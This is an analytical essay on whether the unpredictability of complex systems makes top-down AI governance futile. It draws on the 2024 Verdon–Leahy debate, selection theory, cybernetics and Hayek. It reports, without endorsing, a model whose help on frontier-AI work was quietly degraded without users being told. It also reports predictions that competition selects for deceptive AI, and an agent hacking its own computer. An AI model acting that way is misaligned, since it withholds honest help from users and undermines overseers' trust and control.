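# Does the unpredictability of complex systems make top-down AI governance futile?

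## The 2024 debate between Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy

People who work on AI governance disagree about how far any central authority can steer the technology. One argument for leaving it alone is based on the complexity of society. An economy, like an ecosystem, is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts change their behaviour in response to one another. Forecasts of such systems often fail, partly because the parts also react to the forecast and to any rule based on it. According to this argument, an authority that tries to direct AI will therefore miss its aim or do damage, and society does better to leave AI to competing firms and their customers.

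Top-down governance covers any rules, limits or plans for AI that a central authority sets, and these require very different amounts of foresight. An authority that plans in detail decides who builds which systems and with what hardware, and to do so well it must know roughly what all the builders know. A general rule, such as a duty to test a model before release or to pay for the harm it does, leaves those decisions to the builders, so the authority has to predict only how they will respond. To enforce an outright ban, the authority must recognise the forbidden thing and stop people from making it, which it may manage without knowing how the rest of the economy will develop. Unpredictability therefore weakens the case for detailed planning most, and someone can accept a good deal of it and still support a ban. A ban does, however, prevent people from finding out what the forbidden thing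 would have been good for.

### The two men

The argument's best-known advocate in AI is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts online as "Beff Jezos". He led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and then started the thermal computing company Extropic, as the investor Joe Lonsdale recounts in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. In 2022 he and others founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible under competition. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a transcript of a Twitter conversation, he traced the movement to late-night Twitter conversations in 2021, when the pandemic had left people gloomy and he wanted to spread optimism. He gave a more personal reason in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*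 (2023), saying that understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of nihilism. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified him as Beff Jezos by matching recordings of his voice.

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher. He co-founded EleutherAI, a group known for publishing language models openly, and later the AI safety company Conjecture, which he ran until 2026. He is now US Director at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he says he supports a ban because companies are building systems that they themselves say may outdo humans, and nobody knows how to control them.

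### What they argued

Verdon and Leahy debated for about three hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which released the episode as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* on 3 February 2024. A "doomer" is someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The moderator mostly stayed out of the debate, and viewers came away with opposite impressions. On LessWrong, a forum where many readers share Leahy's fears, someone who leans towards e/acc in practice wrote in *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* that both men performed poorly, especially Leahy. The longest comment on the post defends Leahy almost line by line.

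Leahy opened by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon took about ten minutes to answer, by the reviewer's estimate, and then agreed it was possible that some should. Leahy has since explained that he asks such questions to learn whether evidence of danger could change his opponent's position. For example, he might ask, "If AI as capable as a human were dangerous, would you agree that nobody should publish it for anyone to copy?" If the opponent says no, as Leahy says more than one has, they can skip the evidence of danger because it wouldn't change the opponent's position. If the opponent says yes, Leahy knows what to argue about. Verdon's yes was useful because anyone who grants that a ban could be right in some case can no longer reject bans merely because society is complex, and has to argue about the particular technology and who gets to decide.

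After eight minutes on leaded gasoline, a fuel that sold well for decades until governments banned it, Leahy turned to a hypothetical from physics. Some physicists think the vacuum of space may be only temporarily stable, a "false vacuum". If something tipped one region into a lower energy state, that region would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Leahy asked what people should do if someone found a device that could set this off, and whether they should hide it. Verdon answered with another hypothetical: what if there are dangerous aliens?

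The reviewer begged them to talk about the actual topic. Leahy's defender replied that they already were, which seems right. The device is a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pictures invention as drawing marbles from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black one destroys the civilization that draws it. Anyone who accepts that a black marble is possible accepts that some losses, such as human extinction, would be irreversible and allow no further trial or correction. Competition works by trial and correction, so one would expect it to fail in such cases.

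About fifty minutes in, the debate turned to values. Leahy asked what could ever count against growth if growth is the measure of what is good. Verdon was puzzled that Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. Leahy said that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, then answered that evolution had hard-coded it. Leahy objected that Verdon was mixing "is" and "ought" by moving from how things are to what people should want. The reviewer saw no such mistake, but several commenters did. Whether Verdon made one depends on how he meant the remark. It is harmless as a claim about biology, but it fails as a reason for Leahy to prefer growth to friendship, because the origin of a preference does not settle whether to keep it.

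The subject came up again about an hour and a half into the debate. Verdon said that e/acc aims to maximise free energy, the energy available to do work, and Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the false vacuum. The reviewer called this bad faith, complaining that one can discredit any stated goal by taking it to an extreme. A commenter who otherwise thought Leahy had debated very poorly found the question fair, because Verdon says his ideas come from physical law, and physical laws have no exceptions, even reasonable ones. Another asked how anyone would harness the energy of a decaying vacuum. Verdon did briefly grant that growth and free energy are not the only things he values for their own sake. This is a significant concession, because if other things matter too, competition can produce growth and still go wrong.

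Partway through the debate, Leahy asked whether the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, free for anyone to copy and change. He demanded an answer, said he was only probing Verdon's intuitions, and went straight on to his main question, whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source. Anyone who would keep the blueprints secret but release the AI has to explain why the two cases differ. Verdon's case for open models is mainly political. In the AlphaGrowth conversation, held the day after the debate came out, he argued that governments and large companies will use powerful AI to steer what people think, and that people can resist only if they have their own AI that those bodies do not control. That is a reason to accept some danger from open release, but it does not show how large that danger is.

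The debate turned next to whether a technology favours attack or defence, which greatly affects how dangerous it is. A commenter on *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* contrasted guns with viruses. A machine gun in private hands does not threaten civilization, and giving everyone guns keeps a balance, because a large government has a hundred for every one a person can get. Giving everyone a virus that kills many people after a long delay would destroy that balance, because genetic material is cheap to make, whereas nursing one patient takes a great deal of labour and often fails.

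Verdon and Leahy spent thirty-six minutes on institutions and regulation, more than on any other subject. Leahy's opinion of institutions was nearly as low as Verdon's. In passages that a commenter transcribed, he says that he does not trust today's institutions or leaders with very powerful technology, and that AI is only the most pressing example; fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He thinks people could build institutions that would cope, but have not done so yet. This is perhaps the most useful disagreement in the debate, because both men start from the observation that institutions are weak. Leahy concludes that the technology should be held back until institutions improve, while Verdon concludes that institutions should not have the power to hold it back.

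When Verdon defended people's freedom to build things or to go and live in the woods, Leahy quipped that libertarians are like house cats, who depend on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. His underlying argument was that markets need courts and police. By the same reasoning, he argued that a society has to put bounds on competition and ultimately enforce them with force. He illustrated this with a violent thought experiment that even his defender on LessWrong found inappropriate, though the defender doubted that he meant it as a threat. Verdon objected only mildly at the time, but later, on Twitter, he treated the remark as a call for violence. That reading is hard to sustain. Political theorists commonly hold that the state keeps order by force so that citizens don't have to, and Verdon had said much the same in the AlphaGrowth conversation, where he described law as software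 and violence as the hardware it runs on.

Leahy did not set out his argument about AI directly until two hours and forty minutes into the debate, by the reviewer's count. He argued that if people keep rolling dice and have no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, then "eventually you roll death". If each new technology is a roll with an independent chance *p* of destroying civilization, the chance of surviving *n* rolls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one per cent, civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rolls and less than a one per cent chance of surviving five hundred. Leahy called this "non-ergodic", meaning that an average taken over many players can look healthy even though any single player who goes on long enough is ruined. He does not claim to know which system will go wrong, or when, and his argument requires little prediction. It does assume that *p* stays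 above some fixed level and that the rolling continues.

The reviewer attacked the second of those assumptions, arguing that nobody proposes to keep rolling whatever happens. People will watch how AI develops and slow down if, say, a system told to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* hacks its own computer instead. Another commenter argued that technology has done far more good than harm since the industrial revolution, and that nobody has drawn a black marble yet. The same commenter then countered that much of the good came about because governments stopped mine owners from enriching themselves while their miners lost limbs and died of lung disease. Counting safe draws is also problematic because nobody in a civilization that had drawn a black marble would be alive to count them.

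When Leahy said that people had to work on policy and improve institutions, Verdon agreed that they should do all of that, but thought it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon said only that it was not now, and Leahy shouted that he had no plan. The reviewer sided with Verdon here and compared the worry to planning for overpopulation on Mars. Leahy's defender compared it instead to a comet with a ten per cent chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, where waiting for certainty would be absurd. They disagree about whether there will be clear warning of danger from AI while there is still time to act. Waiting for that warning depends on a fairly demanding forecast about a complex system, and someone who thinks such systems are unpredictable has no special right to make it.

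### The argument in four premises

Each man accused the other of "bait and switch", and Leahy's defender complained that Verdon kept equivocating. The AlphaGrowth conversation partly supports this complaint. In it, Verdon says that self-organizing systems make better policy than any person can, "period", and that people should leave the free market alone. He later says that he does not want zero top-down control, and that some of it can be useful if the touch is "super light". People who talk off the cuff for hours, as he was doing, contradict themselves, but the two positions need different support. Someone who wants a light touch can accept a testing rule, and perhaps a narrow ban. Someone who wants the market left alone has to show that every such measure fails or does more harm than good.

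A related tension appears in Verdon's later interview on Stephen Hsu's podcast Manifold. He says that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that doomers could bring about a bad future by shutting everything down. These claims can hardly both be true as stated. The most charitable way to reconcile them is to say that a central authority has enough power to suppress AI but too little knowledge to guide it. The futility argument then has two parts, one about what a central authority can know and one about the harm its power can do. It rests on four premises.

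1. Nobody can predict a complex adaptive system well enough to control it. Verdon pictures society as a hierarchy in which the people at the top oversee more and can forecast less of it. A central bank, which he describes as turning one knob on the strength of a couple of data points, is close to the most he thinks the top can manage.

2. Variance drives adaptation. Variance here means the spread of different approaches, and of their results, among competing people, firms or policies. Verdon likens an economy to a search algorithm that finds good answers faster when it tries more kinds of answer, and he tells Hsu that doomers want to "kill variance" so that the world will fit their model of it.

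3. The knowledge that control requires lies scattered among many people, and no planner can gather it in one place. This is the knowledge problem of the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom another speaker in the AlphaGrowth conversation wished every doomer would read. Verdon's example is a programmer, who sees within seconds whether a change to the code has worked. Nobody at the top of the hierarchy gets feedback that fast or that detailed.

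4. Central power is fragile, and interested parties capture it. Verdon asks who will keep the controlling body in check, and expects the leading AI companies to shape its rules so as to shut out rivals. Mistakes at the centre also spread: if the head of the Federal Reserve changed interest rates drastically overnight, he says, markets would react chaotically, and the Federal Reserve has only the one knob.

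## Verdon's argument that variance beats central control

Verdon's second premise, that variance drives adaptation, matters more to his argument than the other three. Those are reasons to think that control would fail, whereas this one implies that even competent control would reduce a society's ability to adapt. Verdon set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that he wrote with another early member of the movement around the time he founded Extropic. The list moves from physics to markets to policy.

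### From thermodynamics to markets

The tenets start from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter organises itself when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy, as the sun does for the Earth. England proposed a process called dissipative adaptation, in which the incoming energy keeps pushing the matter from one arrangement into another. Some of these changes absorb energy and release it as heat, and they seldom reverse because heat that has spread out rarely becomes concentrated again. Over time the matter may drift into arrangements that look well suited to absorbing energy from that particular source.

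Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out. In his account, life is matter that has become good at this, evolution is the same process acting on things that copy themselves, and intelligence is a faster version of that process.

The exponential comes from a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run in reverse. If a process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, it is more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^(*Q*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The theorem does not imply that a future with more heat is more likely than a different future with less. A burning log releases a lot of heat and never unburns, but a log can sit in a shed for decades if nothing lights it. To compare two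 outcomes, England also has to account for how easily the matter can reach each one. His work shows that matter can come to look adapted without copying itself, but it does not show that matter must move toward whatever state uses the most energy.

Verdon gets from physics to economics by analogy. He calls firms and states "meta-organisms", larger bodies made up of many people, and says that under capitalism they compete for resources, which tend to go to those most useful to civilization. He concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence, an idea the tenets trace to the philosopher Nick Land. The idea has some merit, since markets solve problems that nobody in them could solve alone, and Hayek made a similar observation without appealing to thermodynamics. But markets direct resources toward what people with money will pay for, which can differ a good deal from what is useful to civilization.

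The last step of the argument goes from what nature favours to what is good. According to the tenets, e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied beneath the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The tenets also change terms, since matter turns free energy into entropy in the early points, but civilization turns it into "utility" in the later ones. Physics has a definition of entropy but not of utility, and a forest fire can produce plenty of entropy without producing anything useful.

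In the interview with Manifold, Verdon defends energy capture as a goal because it is measurable, and says suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. Measurability makes a goal easier to track but is no reason to want it. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Verdon asked Leahy some excellent questions but wished he would not get so carried away with physics metaphors. The case for variance depends only on selection, so it would lose little without those metaphors.

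### Fisher's theorem

In his argument about selection, Verdon relies on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Under the simple form of this theorem, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

The theorem is easy to check for firms if fitness means growth rate. Suppose firm *i* has a share *pᵢ* of an industry and grows at a rate *rᵢ*, and the industry's average growth rate is *r̄*. The firm's share changes at the rate *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*), so firms that grow faster than average gain share. The average growth rate therefore changes at the rate Σ *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)*rᵢ*, which is the variance of the growth rates.

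Verdon says that a society which suppresses variance adapts more slowly, and an example with three firms shows what he means. If the firms are of equal size and grow at 1, 3 and 5 per cent a year, the mean is 3 per cent, and they differ from it by −0.02, 0 and 0.02. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences, 0.000267, so selection at first raises the average growth rate by about 0.027 percentage points a year. If the firms instead grew at −1, 3 and 7 per cent, the variance would be four times as large and the average growth rate would rise four times as fast.

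The theorem holds only under certain conditions. The differences have to be heritable, which for firms means that whatever made one grow faster this year must still be there next year. Selection has no lasting effect when growth comes from luck, and the economist Paul Geroski found that firms' growth is close to random from year to year. The environment also has to stay stable. If tastes or technology change, the fastest growers may become poorly suited to the new conditions, and average fitness can fall however much variance there is. Verdon could answer that a society needs variety in reserve because the world changes. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument about hedging.

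Fitness in this sense also differs from welfare. A cigarette company growing at 5 per cent is fitter than a hospital growing at 1 per cent.

Selection also reduces the variance it depends on. If the three firms kept growing at 1, 3 and 5 per cent for a century, the fastest would have about 87 per cent of the industry, and the variance would have fallen to about a quarter of what it was. New firms can restore the variance if they can enter the industry. If they can't, someone who values variance has a reason to want antitrust law, which is a form of top-down governance.

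### Losses that everyone shares

Competition works well when each failure hurts only the firm that fails. If a hundred firms each face a 2 per cent risk of bankruptcy in every round, about thirteen will be left on average after a hundred rounds, and the chance that all of them have failed is less than one in a million. If some firms are more careful than others, the survivors will mostly be the careful ones, which is how Verdon says selection works.

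The result changes if the 2 per cent is the chance that a round ends in an irreversible loss for everyone. Society then has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rounds, by the arithmetic of Leahy's dice. The loss destroys careful firms along with careless ones, leaving none to select from. Adding firms can even increase the risk. If each of the hundred firms independently ran a 2 per cent risk of destroying everyone, society would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the first round. Nobody knows the true figure for AI. It may be far lower, but showing that would require evidence about AI, not about the benefits of competition elsewhere.

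In the Manifold interview, Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon, saying that doomers would accept as much variance as they could get, provided that the risk of disaster to humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible because disruptive inventions come from the same rare, unpredictable events as disasters, so anyone who cuts off the bad tail of the distribution cuts off the good one too. He argued that the system then becomes rigid and fails when the world around it changes.

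Verdon is right that some rules prevent good outcomes along with bad ones. A regulator who requires long trials for every new drug keeps dangerous drugs off the market and delays good ones. But people have sometimes reduced the risk of disaster while giving up almost nothing good. Governments agreed to keep the last stocks of smallpox virus in two laboratories, and medicine has lost little as a result. AI is probably more like drugs than smallpox, because a model that can find a flaw in software can help someone either attack it or repair it. A limit on general ability would therefore prevent some good uses too. Whether the limit is justified depends on how likely and how bad the disaster is, and Verdon's point about tails doesn't settle that.

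Verdon also argues that halting progress is itself dangerous, because a society that does so could be wiped out by an asteroid that a more advanced one could have deflected. This is a fair argument against stopping forever, but a weak one against delay. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of such an impact during a fifty-year pause is about one in two million.

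Verdon's comparison of an economy to a search algorithm draws on a problem in computer science, in which a program must divide its time between exploiting the best option it has found and exploring for better ones. He says doomers would leave society with only exploitation. The standard mathematics of this problem assumes that any single loss is limited, as it is for a gambler who tries several slot machines and can always afford another pull. Engineers who train robots often can't assume this, because a robot that walks off a roof may be too damaged to use what it learned. They therefore restrict what a robot may try.

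### Whether anyone can steer a chaotic system

In the tenets, Verdon argues that people at the top know too little and are easily corrupted. He adds that they predict the effects of rule changes with simple, "low-order" models, and that small errors in these models soon become large because society is chaotic. Total surveillance would not solve this, he says, because any model a human can understand is too simple for the system.

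A result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, supports him. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, a controller that has *R* responses to *D* kinds of disturbance cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. For example, a central bank that sets one interest rate cannot bring every industry in a country to the state the bank wants.

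But under Ashby's law, a controller who wants only to avoid one outcome needs much less variety than one who wants a precise result. Ashby also pointed out that a passive barrier can replace many separate responses. A tortoise's shell protects it from all sorts of bites and blows without the tortoise having to tell them apart. The law is therefore a strong argument against detailed planning of AI but a much weaker one against a barrier, provided that people can build one that holds.

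Chaos is also less of an obstacle than Verdon suggests. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to steer some chaotic systems with very small corrections. A chaotic system typically passes close to many regular cycles but never settles into them, because they are unstable. The controller waits until the system comes near a chosen cycle, then slightly adjusts a setting so that the next step lands closer to it. Repeating these adjustments keeps the system near the cycle. The method requires predicting only one step ahead, and the necessary information can be estimated from past measurements without knowing the system's equations.

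A textbook model of an insect population shows how this works. Next year's population is *rx*(1 − *x*), where *x* is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum and *r* is a growth setting. At *r* = 3.9 the population is chaotic, but it would stay at one level, about 0.744, if it ever landed there exactly. Near that level, any error grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, so a deviation of 0.001 ruins a forecast in about ten years. But a controller can return the population almost exactly to 0.744 by raising *r* to about 3.91 for a single year. With small corrections like this, the controller can hold the population steady through year twenty without being able to forecast that far ahead.

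This refutes the claim that chaos by itself makes control impossible, but it doesn't show that a government can control an economy the same way. The method works best on systems with few variables, fixed rules, and quick and accurate measurements. People in an economy, unlike insects, can also learn the controller's plans and adjust to them. And the controller must survive its errors long enough to correct them, so the method offers no protection against an irreversible loss that comes without warning. Still, a central bank does something roughly similar when it moves interest rates a little, watches what happens and moves them again. Verdon's remaining objections, about poor information and corruption, need to be supported by evidence about actual institutions.

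### What competition selects for

Several writers in the rationalist and AI safety communities accept that competition is powerful, and fear it for that reason. The best-known statement of this view is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out all profit. If every farm filtered its waste, at $300 a month, each would earn $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others have to copy him or fall behind, and eventually nobody earns anything.

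Here selection works exactly as Fisher's theorem describes, with the fitter farm gaining on the others, but everyone ends up poorer. A rule that every farm must run a filter would fix this, and the rule-maker would need to know very little about fish farming. Alexander hoped that in the long term a superintelligence with human values could end such traps, which is close to the single dominant AI that Verdon fears. But someone can agree with Alexander about the traps without wanting a superintelligence to end them.

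Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires only that things vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions because developers build many versions and copy the ones that do well. He predicts that companies and armies under pressure from rivals will hand more and more decisions to the most effective systems, and that selfish or deceptive systems will spread if those traits help them compete, even if no developer wants them to.

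In the Manifold interview, Verdon answers that doomers project human greed onto machines. He says today's systems start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down, with little interest in their own survival. He allows that this could change, and says threats to bomb data centres would then provoke the conflict doomers fear. But he also believes that all systems adapt so as to persist. If that is right, competition should eventually produce AI systems that try to persist, whether or not anyone threatens them.

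Mowshowitz thinks the disagreement is mainly about values. He argued in December 2023 that Verdon would accept a future without humans as long as intelligence flourished, though he guessed that only about 15 per cent of people who use the e/acc label would agree. The tenets do say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. They also say, without offering evidence, that nobody need worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences taking over, because conscious ones will outcompete them. In 2026 Verdon sounded more accommodating, saying that people could keep their biological brains and that AI might help them live longer and become more intelligent.

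Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, argued with Verdon and other e/acc members for almost four hours in September 2023. He released the recording in December 2025 as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*. In his summary, e/acc members think superintelligence is unlikely to bring doom because doom would break the rule that speeding up new technology always has the best expected result. Shapira expects superintelligence to be an exception. The evidence for such a rule can come only from past technologies, so it has the same weakness as counting safe draws from Bostrom's urn.

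### Verdon's position in 2026

By the time of the Manifold interview, in June 2026, Verdon's greatest fear was a large gap in AI power. He says a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict and dominate them, and that if each great power built one supreme AI, the rivalry could end in major wars. He wants to spread the technology through open source and a constitutional right to own AI computing hardware, like the American right to bear arms. He had discussed this "Second Amendment for AI" as early as December 2024, in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. His fear is in tension with his faith in selection, because markets can also concentrate power, as in the example of the three firms, where selection left one with most of the industry.

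Verdon still accepts light government control, though he says he once favoured pure decentralization. He argues that only a few bits of information can reach the top, so only a few bits of control should come back down. He might accept some regulation of AI on those terms, but he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope, and that no regulation is best until people understand how the technology works. By his own account of complex systems, they may never understand it well. A ban also contains about as few bits as an instruction can, and he objects to it on the grounds that enforcement would require control over every chip and every person in a basement.

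Verdon cites a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government as evidence that concentrated AI power backfires. The dispute in fact involved two separate conflicts. In the first, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a judge blocked the designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), though a second case was still pending.

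The other conflict concerned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected users because of its hacking ability, and in June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, so the company shut both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

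Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models, and that the government could reimpose the controls.

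Verdon, who spoke while the models were still offline, said that Anthropic had brought this on itself. It had built a uniquely powerful model, lost control of it to the military and then lost the right to sell it. He said there would have been no such clash if OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had built equally strong models. This treats the two conflicts as one, and later events count against the prediction, because the government still intervened when there was a second strong developer. Sobhan also reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

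Verdon also accused Anthropic of sabotaging knowledge about machine learning and quietly poisoning users' "source of truth". He was referring to a passage in Fable's long safety document, in which Anthropic said it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a silent switch to a weaker model. "Poisoning" is too strong a word, but Verdon had a real grievance, because users could not know they were getting worse help. Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch visible, after researchers had complained in public.

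The episode is better evidence about government power than about whether complex systems can be predicted. On a Friday evening, a government cut off a product used worldwide without giving detailed reasons, which is the kind of central power Verdon warns about. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the threat of another shutdown could be a continuing worry for Anthropic as it plans to sell shares to the public. But the government used powers it already had, and more competition among AI companies would not have removed them. Legal limits on when and how it may use them might have helped. Verdon told Manifold that he was aligned with the administration and thought its AI policy had been good so far.

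## The knowledge problem and regulation designed to answer it

Verdon's third premise, the knowledge problem, does not depend on physics. Hayek developed it when many economists believed that a government with good data could run an economy better than markets did. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody could collect the data, because they exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by many people.

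### How prices carry knowledge

Hayek uses the example of tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price might rise from $20 to $25 a kilogram. A canner who can switch to glass for the equivalent of $22 does so, while a solder maker with no good substitute pays the higher price. The remaining tin goes to the people who would find it hardest to replace, though few of them know why it became scarce. To get the same result by decree, a planner would have to know what switching would cost every user, and many users work that out only when the price rises.

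Hayek was writing about knowledge of particular times and places, such as who has an idle machine or which ship is sailing half empty. He contrasted this with scientific knowledge, which he granted a well-chosen group of experts might command best. Some of what AI regulators need to know is scientific. For example, a laboratory can test whether a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator can also ask them what they know. But no regulator can collect in advance the scattered knowledge of how nurses, farmers and programmers will find it useful to work with a model.

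In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), Hayek turned from knowledge to prediction, arguing that scientists who study something as complex as a market or an ecosystem can predict only general patterns. Darwin's theory, for example, rules out horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals but cannot predict which species will appear next. In *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek added that computers would not remove this limit, because finding out the particular facts is harder than calculating with them. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed this. AI has certainly made facts easier to collect, but the canner's cost of switching to glass will not be in any database until the canner has a reason to work it out.

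Predicting a pattern can be enough to justify a rule. Someone who expects that companies in a race will neglect safety doesn't need to know which company will do so, or when.

### Which rules the argument hits

Hayek still saw a role for government in setting general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) compared such rules to the Highway Code and central planning to ordering people where to drive. When a government announces a rule in advance and applies it to everyone, people can plan around it and use knowledge that the government lacks. In *The Freedom of the Prices*, Makovi connects this view of law to Hayek's theory of prices and thinks it is relevant to modern regulation that dictates methods in detail.

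Hayek accepted building regulations and factory laws, provided that governments meant them to last and did not use them to favour particular people. He also accepted a ban on poisonous substances, which he called "fully compatible with the preservation of competition" in *The Road to Serfdom*. He thought the only question was whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

By this standard, the knowledge problem counts against detailed planning, case-by-case licensing of models without published criteria, and sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline. A ban on one type of AI system raises the same question as a ban on a poison. Scattered knowledge makes the losses from such a ban hard to estimate, but it does not show that they are too great.

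### Andreessen and the libertarian scholars

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the more sweeping claim that Hayek's knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system". He also writes that the centre "knows nothing" and that markets prevent monopolies. Hayek himself thought that competition needed a carefully designed legal framework, and that aspiring monopolists often got the state to help them. Andreessen also calls preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder, but anyone who counts those lives also has to count the lives AI might take.

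His firm's policy proposals are more moderate. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, argue for regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving model development alone. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* details this approach. Laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust would apply to AI as before, and children would get extra protection. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish some basic facts, such as who built the model, what it is for and which languages it supports.

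Those facts do not cover how a model could be misused. For that, a16z suggests that a federal office could test whether models help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or can evade human control. The firm thus accepts that a central body can learn something important about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the centre knows nothing. a16z does not say what should happen to a model that does badly in these tests.

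The firm also argues that AI creates no new net risk of cyberattack because it helps attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, because the risk still rises if attackers gain more than defenders, or gain sooner.

Another difficulty is that a16z wants Congress, not the states, to set the rules for building models. In the Twitter conversation with Andreessen that diyhpl.us transcribed, Verdon praised American states for trying different COVID policies, which let the country learn what worked while China relied on a single policy. By that reasoning, fifty AI laws should be better than one. a16z's *Who regulates AI* replies that one large state could set the rules for the whole country. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, adds that the compliance costs of different states' rules would add up. These are reasonable answers, but they imply that decentralized experiments work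 best when their effects stay local. Decentralized experiments should then work less well for AI systems whose failures spread.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defends "permissionless innovation" in his 2014 book of that name. Under this approach, people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and courts and regulators deal with most problems as they arise. Thierer would rely on product liability, consumer protection and the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine and finance. He has also urged Congress to temporarily stop states from regulating AI while people learn more.

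Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, bases his argument on emergent order, the order that arises in markets and languages without anyone designing it. In *Getting Out of Control* (2021), he advises leaders to shape the conditions in which people act rather than dictate results. On AI, he wants legislators to start with a specific harm and check whether existing law already covers it.

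Both men therefore accept a good deal of law. Thierer even allows exceptions to his default when there is a compelling case of serious harm, so he and Leahy disagree mainly about how strong that case must be and who has to make it.

Relying on existing law has a drawback that Hayek would have recognised. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI complains that nobody knows where the legal lines are. Without written rules, companies find it hard to plan and officials are more likely to improvise.

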